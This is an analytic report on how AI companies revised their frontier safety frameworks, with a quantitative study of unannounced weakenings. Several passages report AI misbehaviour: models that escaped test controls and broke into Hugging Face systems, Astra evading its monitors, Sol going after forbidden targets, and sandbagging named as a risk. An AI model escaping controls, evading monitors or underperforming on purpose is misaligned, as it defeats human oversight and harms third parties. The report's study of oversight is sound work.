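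A rule about stopping development also depends on testing during development. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 ties testing mainly to releases and large internal deployments, and adds a checkpoint during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify one. OpenAI explained that new reasoning methods let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. This is a good reason not to rely on a compute trigger alone, but it doesn't explain why tests during training should become conditional. The changelog mentions the automated tests but not the removal of the compute trigger.

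### Which risks OpenAI looks for

In the Beta, OpenAI warned that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream on "unknown unknowns" to find the missing ones. The Preparedness team had to watch for new categories and argue for adding them. Version 2 contains neither the warning nor the workstream. Its introduction instead begins with OpenAI's belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm.

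OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically under version 2, and it added a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. That list includes sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards, neither of which the Beta named as a category. Version 2 therefore names more dangers, but it omits the Beta's warning that its list of categories was probably incomplete. The changelog includes the new categories but not the removal of that warning.

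OpenAI openly dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion risks don't fit these criteria and mostly need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

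Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, since OpenAI would still have to do its own part even if it needed help from society. The Beta supports the objection. It defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called a model with that ability "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a weapon could surely cause severe harm. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that no such model was near, or that nobody could measure the ability well, but neither would be a reason to think the risk falls below the new bar for severity.

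OpenAI gave more specific reasons for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It said that outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that the scarcity of materials is already an obstacle to building a weapon.

The Beta had only one sentence on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. That sentence required evidence that a Critical model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Version 2 has an appendix on safeguards against a misaligned model and requires such safeguards when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber abilities internally on a large scale. AI Lab Watch called this coverage much better than before but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate.

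### Outsiders, derived models and rivals

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations, and that it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Under version 2, outsiders test a model if OpenAI decides a release warrants deeper testing and that testing is "available and feasible". Version 2 also drops the general promise of government access. OpenAI mentioned none of these changes in the changelog or the announcement, although it did disclose there that it was "deprioritizing" safety drills, which the Beta had scheduled at least once a year. The rest of version 2 doesn't provide for drills.

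A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI distills (trains to imitate a larger model), fine-tunes or compresses. If the parent model was below the High threshold, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. This usually makes sense, because a compressed copy rarely outperforms its parent. But fine-tuning can add skills, and if the parent was just below the threshold, a small gain could push the derived model over it. The main text still covers derived models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI might not notice such an increase without testing.

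Version 2 also introduced a clause about competitors. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust" its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

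These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's policy at the time, which set no such minimum for safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards and is lower when they are weaker. Williams and colleagues' doubts about whether one company can assess another's protections apply here too. OpenAI described the clause more plainly in its announcement ("we may adjust our requirements") than in the changelog, which called it an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another actor released a dangerous system. A reader could easily take the changelog's wording as a promise to keep the requirements unchanged.

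A less conspicuous passage in version 2 also lets rivals affect release decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their protections. The competitor clause's conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI having to acknowledge it.

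### Astra and the first Critical rating

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) identified one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that another, unreleased model played a key role.

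Version 2 had warned of something close to this. Its entry on High cyber abilities says that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But the requirement attached to that warning was too narrow, because it covered large-scale internal use and didn't mention tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

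On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The Beta contains a worked example of a similar situation, but in the example the Preparedness team forecasts the Critical rating six months ahead, whereas OpenAI gave its warning about Astra when the model already existed. In the example, OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms that they work.

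The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety. Version 2 of the framework, unlike the Beta, assigns the team no duties, so disbanding it would not have breached version 2.

OpenAI first responded to the Astra finding by pausing "internal activities involving Astra" that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. New monitoring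 added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it covered. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were already sufficient for release. Experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

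Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads "halt further development". None of its posts describes a complete halt. In its September post, OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and said the pause covered "certain" training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework's word was "halt".

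OpenAI could argue that until 1 September it only suspected that Astra was Critical, so the duty to halt hadn't formally begun. That is a fair reading of the table of thresholds, but another passage also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI could also argue that the August security requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. This is plausible too, but OpenAI never published a Critical standard to match the one for High, so outsiders can't check whether Astra met it.

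The September post does say that the safeguards must keep malicious users from mounting serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the July incident, Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too low. AI Lab Watch had made the same complaint about the framework in 2025.

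On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added the caveat that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. This somewhat weakens the case for the release, because monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified it. OpenAI said that the evasions came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the problem alongside the improvements.

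OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before the first Critical model, but it released that model without the update. "Expect" is on the second rung of the ladder of strength, so OpenAI didn't break a firm promise.

Even so, the written threshold seems to have had some effect. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof and accepted delays to its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from the framework, because the company already had reason to slow down after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into another firm's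 systems.

### The rewrite and the legal framework

OpenAI announced the rewrite in the 18 August post, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, with monitoring, alignment and security measures that apply throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. The basic scheme did, but OpenAI had rewritten much of the text in 2025, including the threshold that Astra reached.

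The changes OpenAI described in August would add safeguards, although rewriting a stopping rule just as it starts to apply looks convenient. The incident had exposed a real gap in a framework focused mainly on releases, and critics questioned why the gap existed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI said it had always closely monitored its highest-risk work, and told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

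OpenAI does not appear to have published a third edition of the framework as of early December 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the company's safeguards from research through release.

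Some of OpenAI's practices have since gone beyond the 2025 text. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This restores some of the outside scrutiny that version 2 made optional, though as a pilot program.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, had already filled some of version 2's gaps. It explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also returns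 nuclear and radiological weapons to the main list of risks and adds a category for loss of control.

Persuasion also returns, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had dropped it from its framework in 2025, then a year later included it in a document written to satisfy regulators. The commitment is weak, since OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets capability tiers for the other risks but not for this one, and prefers to monitor for misuse after release.

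Under the legal framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework has no competitor clause. Its top cyber tier repeats version 2's definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development. The framework states only that a model "may be approved for continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update to the legal framework. That promise doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting. Of the two documents, only the Preparedness Framework contains an explicit duty to halt.

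## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three other records of revision

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also revised their safety frameworks, with more varied results than Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepMind made its framework vaguer in September 2025 and stricter in April 2026. In April 2026, Meta relaxed its rule for releasing high-risk models but also added dozens of commitments. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing an explanation, and three of those revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened.

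### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind lists four editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework's capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless DeepMind adds safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented the second edition as a move to "stronger security protocols".

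Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits several details from Version 2.0 (2025). Version 3.1 (2026) strengthens other parts of the text but doesn't restore those details.

| Subject | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress fast enough to cross the first research threshold | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
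| Safety cases after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | "may be updated" in response to monitoring, including reports of incidents |
| Who approves safety decisions | "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils as examples | "appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0, plus a short section on governance that names no body |
| Holding a model back | A response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | No such sentence | No such sentence |
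| Rivals' weaker safeguards | Not listed as a factor in deployment | A factor in deployment | A factor in deployment |
| Recommended security for weapons and cyber thresholds | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |

The research threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The most visible change is the removal of "2x", but "e.g." had marked that number as only an example. Replacing the years 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates" probably matters more, because the years gave a fixed baseline. Suppose a typical year in that period produced one unit of progress, and AI tools then raised the pace to 1.6 units in one year and 2.1 in the next. The pace has more than doubled compared with 2020 to 2024, but it has risen only about 31 percent compared with the year before, which DeepMind could reasonably say is not substantial. Either comparison fits "historical rates". Anthropic and OpenAI both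 kept a number in their equivalent thresholds.

DeepMind also removed the words "can or" from the start of the definition. In February a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up progress that much, and in September only if it "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace but hadn't yet been used to do so would have counted under the older text and doesn't under the newer one. DeepMind explained in 3.0 that it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can rely partly on evidence about its own progress. That is a fair reason for watching its own laboratories, but a weaker one for waiting until the acceleration has happened. DeepMind does also set alert thresholds that are meant to give earlier warning.

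Other thresholds became less precise too. Version 2.0 had one cyberattack threshold for models that drastically cut the cost of attacking poorly defended organizations, and another for models that cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Version 3.0 has a single threshold, for models that give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lost its reference to laboratory protocols, but it now covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" rather than only low-resourced ones. Stelling and colleagues lowered DeepMind's scores for the loss of precision.

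In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Defining a threshold by the harm that could result, instead of by a particular task, has an advantage because attackers may find a route that nobody listed. But "sharpened" is an odd description of an edit that removed a multiple, a range of years and a cost figure. Under 3.0, a model that crosses no threshold automatically counts as safe enough to develop and deploy, so the vaguer definitions give DeepMind more room to decide which models need a safety case.

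The change from named councils to a "governance function" is smaller than it looks. Version 2.0 listed the three councils only as examples, using the words "such as", so DeepMind never promised that any particular one would approve a response plan. It did promise that one of them, the AGI Safety Council, would periodically review its implementation of the framework. Under version 3.0, DeepMind still assesses its own adherence, now yearly, but outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible.

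The sentence about putting a model on hold was the closest thing in 2.0 to a pause commitment, and neither the new text nor the announcement explains its removal. Because the sentence said "may", DeepMind dropped a stated option rather than a promise. Its firm condition on release became broader. In February, DeepMind needed an approved safety case before making a model generally available. Since September, it has needed one before any external deployment and before large-scale internal use of models that cross a research threshold. For development, 3.0 requires only adequate security and explicitly says that deployment safeguards aren't a condition of "further development".

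#### Rivals in the deployment decision

Version 3.0 lists factors that DeepMind may weigh when judging whether its safeguards are good enough for release. One is the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. DeepMind reasons that if those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. They are right about deployment, but version 2.0 already let DeepMind compare its models with others when setting security levels.

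DeepMind changed the wording of that older comparison. In February, it wrote that it might lower the recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September, the condition was that the other models "have weaker security applied". The new wording lets DeepMind lower its security when its rivals have weaker security, even if their models have caused harm.

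Rivals affect how much protection a DeepMind model needs after it crosses a misuse threshold, but not whether it crosses one, because DeepMind measures that against a world without generative AI. The provision is therefore narrower than a clause that suspends the whole policy, and rivals' safeguards are only one of several factors. But it lacks the conditions in OpenAI's competitor clause, so DeepMind doesn't have to tell the public when it relies on a rival's weak safeguards.

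#### What 3.0 added

DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list five months earlier. DeepMind labeled the threshold exploratory but still recommended a security level for it and required a safety case before release.

Some of DeepMind's wording became firmer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In 2.0 it wrote "we intend to evaluate" its most powerful models, and in 3.0 it wrote "we conduct a risk assessment" before a new frontier model's first external deployment. In 3.0 it also set out criteria for accepting risk and promised to update the framework at least once a year. In a new note, DeepMind warns that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its own judgments will often be partly subjective. The warning is honest,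 and it also gives DeepMind more discretion, because DeepMind says in the same note that it will balance safety with innovation.

In February, DeepMind wrote in its section on misalignment that automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning "is an effective mitigation" once the model becomes able to undermine human control. In September, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and the whole section "illustrative only". The later claim is easier to defend, but it commits DeepMind to less. DeepMind also added that advanced AI research abilities could weaken human control, so the safety cases at the thresholds for those abilities cover part of the misalignment problem.

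Zhu counts 17 commitments that DeepMind weakened or removed between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, seven that it strengthened and eight that it added. When DeepMind announced version 3.0, it described the new threshold and the extension to internal use but did not fully identify any of the 17 weakened or removed commitments.

Every DeepMind revision since February 2025 has kept, almost word for word, the caveat that its security recommendations will work only if the whole frontier AI field adopts them, and will otherwise be of limited use to society. Anthropic built its 2026 rewrite around a similar point. DeepMind was already presenting its security levels as recommendations to the field a year earlier.

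#### The April 2026 edition

By Zhu's count, DeepMind strengthened 10 commitments, added 11 and weakened six in version 3.1. The main addition is a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that can evade oversight. The lower tier narrows version 3.0's automatic approval, since a model must now be below both kinds of threshold to qualify.

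With the threshold for evading oversight, DeepMind turns the old illustrative section into a commitment. When a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind "will carry out" periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, DeepMind will add safeguards.

DeepMind also raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds to Level 2+, which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It says only that the measures "may include" steps such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025 from the threats its ASL-3 security had to stop.

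In a smaller edit, version 3.1 closed a large loophole by dropping the words "for example". Under version 3.0, DeepMind would accept a model's risk "if, for example," certain criteria held, so it could also have accepted a model that met none of them. But one of the criteria is still easy to satisfy, because DeepMind can pass a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it "otherwise" considers the security adequate.

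The weakenings are mostly modest. DeepMind now promises to have the framework "reviewed" each year rather than "updated". It can skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, DeepMind reassessed a new version of a model if it was more capable. Now it must also believe the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 also omits a second misalignment level, for models whose reasoning can no longer be monitored effectively. DeepMind's only entry for that level had been that it was researching the problem, so removing it dropped no safeguard, but the framework no longer identifies the point at which monitoring, its main safeguard, would stop working.

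DeepMind explained version 3.1 in its first itemized list of changes, which has six entries, and in a short note added to the September 2025 post. It wrote in the note that the lower thresholds should help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new edition, this was the only version that DeepMind published without a press release. The edition with the best balance of changes got the least publicity, which is some evidence against the idea that companies advertise whatever makes them look careful.

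### Meta

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) sorted models into three tiers, each with an instruction: "Stop development" for Critical, "Do not release" for High and "Release" for Moderate. Meta defined the tiers through threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward a catastrophe such as the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. It was High if it gave significant help without making the scenario possible.

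The word "uniquely" made this test hard to meet. However dangerous Meta's model was, it would arguably not uniquely enable the scenario if an attacker could already carry it out with another company's model. Stelling and colleagues list the phrase among the provisions that measure risk relative to competitors.

At the Critical tier, Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would "update our Framework with the new threat scenarios" and test the model again, perhaps placing it in a lower tier. This is defensible, since a model that helps with one step may not make the whole attack possible, but it meant that Meta could end a pause by rewriting the policy that had caused it. Even at this tier, Meta promised to protect the model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

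#### The replaced file

In March 2025 Meta replaced the file on its website with a different text still labeled version 1.1. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that equaled the frontier without exceeding it. Meta published no account of the change. Zhu found it by comparing archived copies, and it is one of only two material changes among the nine files that companies replaced in this way.

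The other edit, also in Meta's file, probably made the policy stricter. The rule against release had applied to models that gave significant help toward a catastrophic outcome, and in the new file it applied to help toward a threat scenario. A threat scenario is only one step toward a catastrophe, so a model should meet the new condition sooner. Meta's table of tiers had used the term "threat scenario" from the start, so the edit may only have corrected an inconsistency.

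The narrower scope could have mattered a good deal because Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time. A company that catches up with the frontier and then releases the weights can spread dangerous abilities much more widely than the company that got there first. Two readers who downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart would have disagreed about whether the policy applied to a model that had caught up in this way, and neither would have had reason to suspect that the texts differed.

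#### The 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* replaced the old framework in April 2026. At the High tier, it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta disclosed the change in its changelog, quoted by Zhu, which gives both phrases.

The two rules differ less than their labels do. Under the old one, Meta would add safeguards to a High model until its risk fell to Moderate, and could then release it. Under the new one, Meta will deploy a High model only if safeguards reduce its risk to Moderate or lower and there is "strong additional evidence" that they can withstand attack. The default changed from withholding a High model to allowing its release under conditions, but the standard of proof rose. Zhu codes the change as a weakening under the rule for mixed cases, which shows why those cases need a closer look.

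A change in Meta's business may help explain it. In 2025 the company wrote that it intended to keep releasing its models openly, a statement the new framework omits. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so for an open model "do not release" is almost the only safe rule. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Muse Spark, which Meta released as it announced the framework, was a closed model and a shift away from the company's open-source strategy. Meta can monitor a closed model and keep its safeguards in place, which makes "deploy with mitigations" a more reasonable rule than it would have been in 2025. Meta hasn't given this as its reason, and the new framework still allows open releases.

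The 2026 edition no longer directly states Meta's commitment to stop developing a Critical model it cannot mitigate. The 2025 introduction said that in this case "we will stop development" and apply the measures in a table. The 2026 version of that sentence mentions only the measures. Elsewhere in the 2026 introduction, however, Meta says that it would "deploy or develop" a model that substantially contributes to a threat scenario once it has validated safeguards, which implies that development has to wait for them.

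Most of the other changes make the framework stricter. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", so a model can now reach the threshold even if other tools would also help an attacker. This removed a comparison with rivals seven months after DeepMind added one. Meta also made loss of control a third area of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

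Zhu counts 57 new commitments, the most in any revision of a company framework, along with 13 strengthened and 11 weakened. Many of the new commitments concern disclosure. In 2025 Meta planned to "continue sharing relevant information" about its evaluations, but now it "will publish" a preparedness report for each frontier model release, open or closed. The report must explain the risk rating and the reasons for deployment, and compare the results with those of similar models. It must also disclose problems that would make the safety tests less reliable, such as signs that training has taught a model to obscure its reasoning. Meta will also regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from its internal use of models, though it will give the authorities a summary only "as appropriate".

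The new version also specifies who makes release decisions. In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Now the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model to a tier, and the Chief AI Officer approves its deployment. This makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but the decision isn't independent, because the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the team that builds the models, according to Bloomberg, and the director works under Wang's supervision.

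Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", and the additions support that description. It also said that the company's approach to safety had to scale with the technology. That does little to explain any particular edit, since better technology could justify stricter or looser rules.

### xAI

xAI published two drafts of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025, a finished edition that August, and two further editions, in December 2025 and June 2026, under the title Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Zhu looked for a changelog, announcement or other statement about each of the four revisions and found none.

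| Revision | Weakened or removed | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

xAI's August edition made several promises optional by changing the February edition's "would" to "may". It also began one offer to outsiders with the phrase "As necessities dictate".

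The most important loss was outside testing. In February xAI committed to having external red teams, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give outside experts and government agencies unredacted copies of what it publishes. Those readers could check xAI's reasoning and see what it had withheld from the public, but they could not test whether the safeguards hold up under attack. xAI also began requiring the outsiders to be "vetted and qualified", where before they only had to be "qualified". Vetting is sensible for people who will see sensitive material, but it also gives xAI more control over who examines its work.

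The August edition improved on the draft in places. METR credited it with adding a condition for halting deployment. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 percent for its protections for employees who report violations, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on that criterion.

Two days after publishing the August edition, xAI replaced the file. The only change was the removal of "AISI", an abbreviation used by government AI safety institutes, from the list of organizations xAI had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu didn't count this as material because xAI kept the filter. But the edit removed the suggestion that a government body had helped design the filter, and xAI didn't explain this either.

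#### The dishonesty limit

In December 2025 xAI still said it would deploy only models with a dishonesty rate below "1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. It planned to add limits based on other benchmarks, but in June 2026 it replaced the MASK limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each identified risk, "incorporating a margin of security".

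The old limit was very lax, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would have passed. A good score on one honesty benchmark is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The new wording is broader, applying to every risk that xAI identifies and to the overall level of risk. But its margin is unspecified, so nobody outside xAI can check whether a model meets it, whereas anyone who could run the benchmark could have checked the old limit. xAI could have kept the number and added the broader criteria, as it had seemed to promise when it planned more thresholds.

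The new text uses the term "systemic risk", the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models. xAI may have rewritten its framework to suit European rules. If so, removing a measurement was an odd choice, because risk tiers under the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to be measurable.

Without a company's own account of why it made these changes, any explanation is a guess. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may drop a commitment because it was badly designed, or simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Both are possible here. xAI could have argued that MASK was the wrong test, and many researchers would probably have agreed.

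### Microsoft and Naver

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. A year later it changed this to at least every twelve months, describing the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have treated a legal minimum as a reason to do less than it had volunteered.

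Naver, a South Korean internet company, used to aim to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. Its July 2026 edition replaces this schedule with assessments before and after launch. In a press release, Naver said it had replaced a single performance-based criterion with separate ones for context, use case and impact. That may suit a company that builds AI into many products, but rapid improvement between launches no longer automatically triggers a test.

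### How the three records differ

DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened in their latest revisions, so neither company's newest edition is its weakest, as would usually be the case if companies simply weakened their caveats over time. xAI comes closer to that pattern, although its December 2025 edition was a modest improvement on the one before.

DeepMind and xAI both dropped numbers that outsiders could have used to check their decisions. Meta had no comparable number. In 2025 it wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure definitively how much a model helps an attacker, and it left that judgment to senior staff. In 2026 it mostly added a duty to publish the evidence behind such judgments. DeepMind's additions were mainly new thresholds and better security, and it still promises much less public reporting than Meta does.

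The companies also differ in how easily a reader can tell that a policy has been weakened. Meta stated its most conspicuous weakening plainly in its changelog, but it had changed the scope of the previous edition without changing the version number. DeepMind described its less precise thresholds as sharper ones. Readers can find xAI's changes only by comparing its editions line by line, and the editions do not explain why the changes were made.

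## Counting the changes in company safety frameworks

Selective quotation can make a company look as if it is retreating or improving. Zhu's *Silent Revision* tries to avoid this by comparing successive editions of company safety frameworks commitment by commitment and counting the changes. It also checks how many of those changes each company told its readers about. Companies weakened, removed or moved about three existing commitments for every one they strengthened, though they also added many new ones. In their own accounts of the changes, they fully identified only about a third.

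### From 710 entries to a rate

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Five, including Amazon and NVIDIA, had never issued a second edition. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced commitments through twelve of those.

For each revision, Zhu listed every commitment in the older edition. Zhu counted a sentence as a commitment if its grammatical subject was the company or a named role within it, and if it stated a promise, plan, option or standing practice. Zhu then matched each commitment with its counterpart in the newer edition and sorted the outcomes, along with any additions, into the six categories described earlier. The resulting sheet has 710 entries. Some commitments appear more than once because Zhu traced each company's commitments afresh at every revision.

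Zhu then compared each material change with the revision account, the company's own published description of what it had changed, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. News coverage and employees' personal posts didn't count.

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 includes examples of each answer. In its announcement, the company said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu coded the loss of the old training pause as *announced*. In the same post, the company gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but didn't mention that a fourfold rise in effective compute would no longer trigger a full round of tests, so that change counts as *partly announced*. Anthropic wrote nothing about dropping its list of capabilities that needed more investigation,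 so that change is *silent*.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. There are two versions of it, because a partly announced change could reasonably go either way. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partly announced ones, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

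Anthropic's revision had 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. Counting the partly announced and silent changes together gives a strict rate of 67 percent (58/86), and counting only the silent ones gives a lenient rate of 31 percent (27/86).

### Direction

Across the twelve revisions, companies made material changes to 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or moved 230 (75 percent, 95 percent interval 70 to 80) and strengthened the other 76. They also added 173 commitments.

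| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict (95% interval) | Silent, lenient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% (45–66) | 15% (9–25) |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% (57–76) | 31% (23–42) |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% (42–71) | 24% (13–39) |
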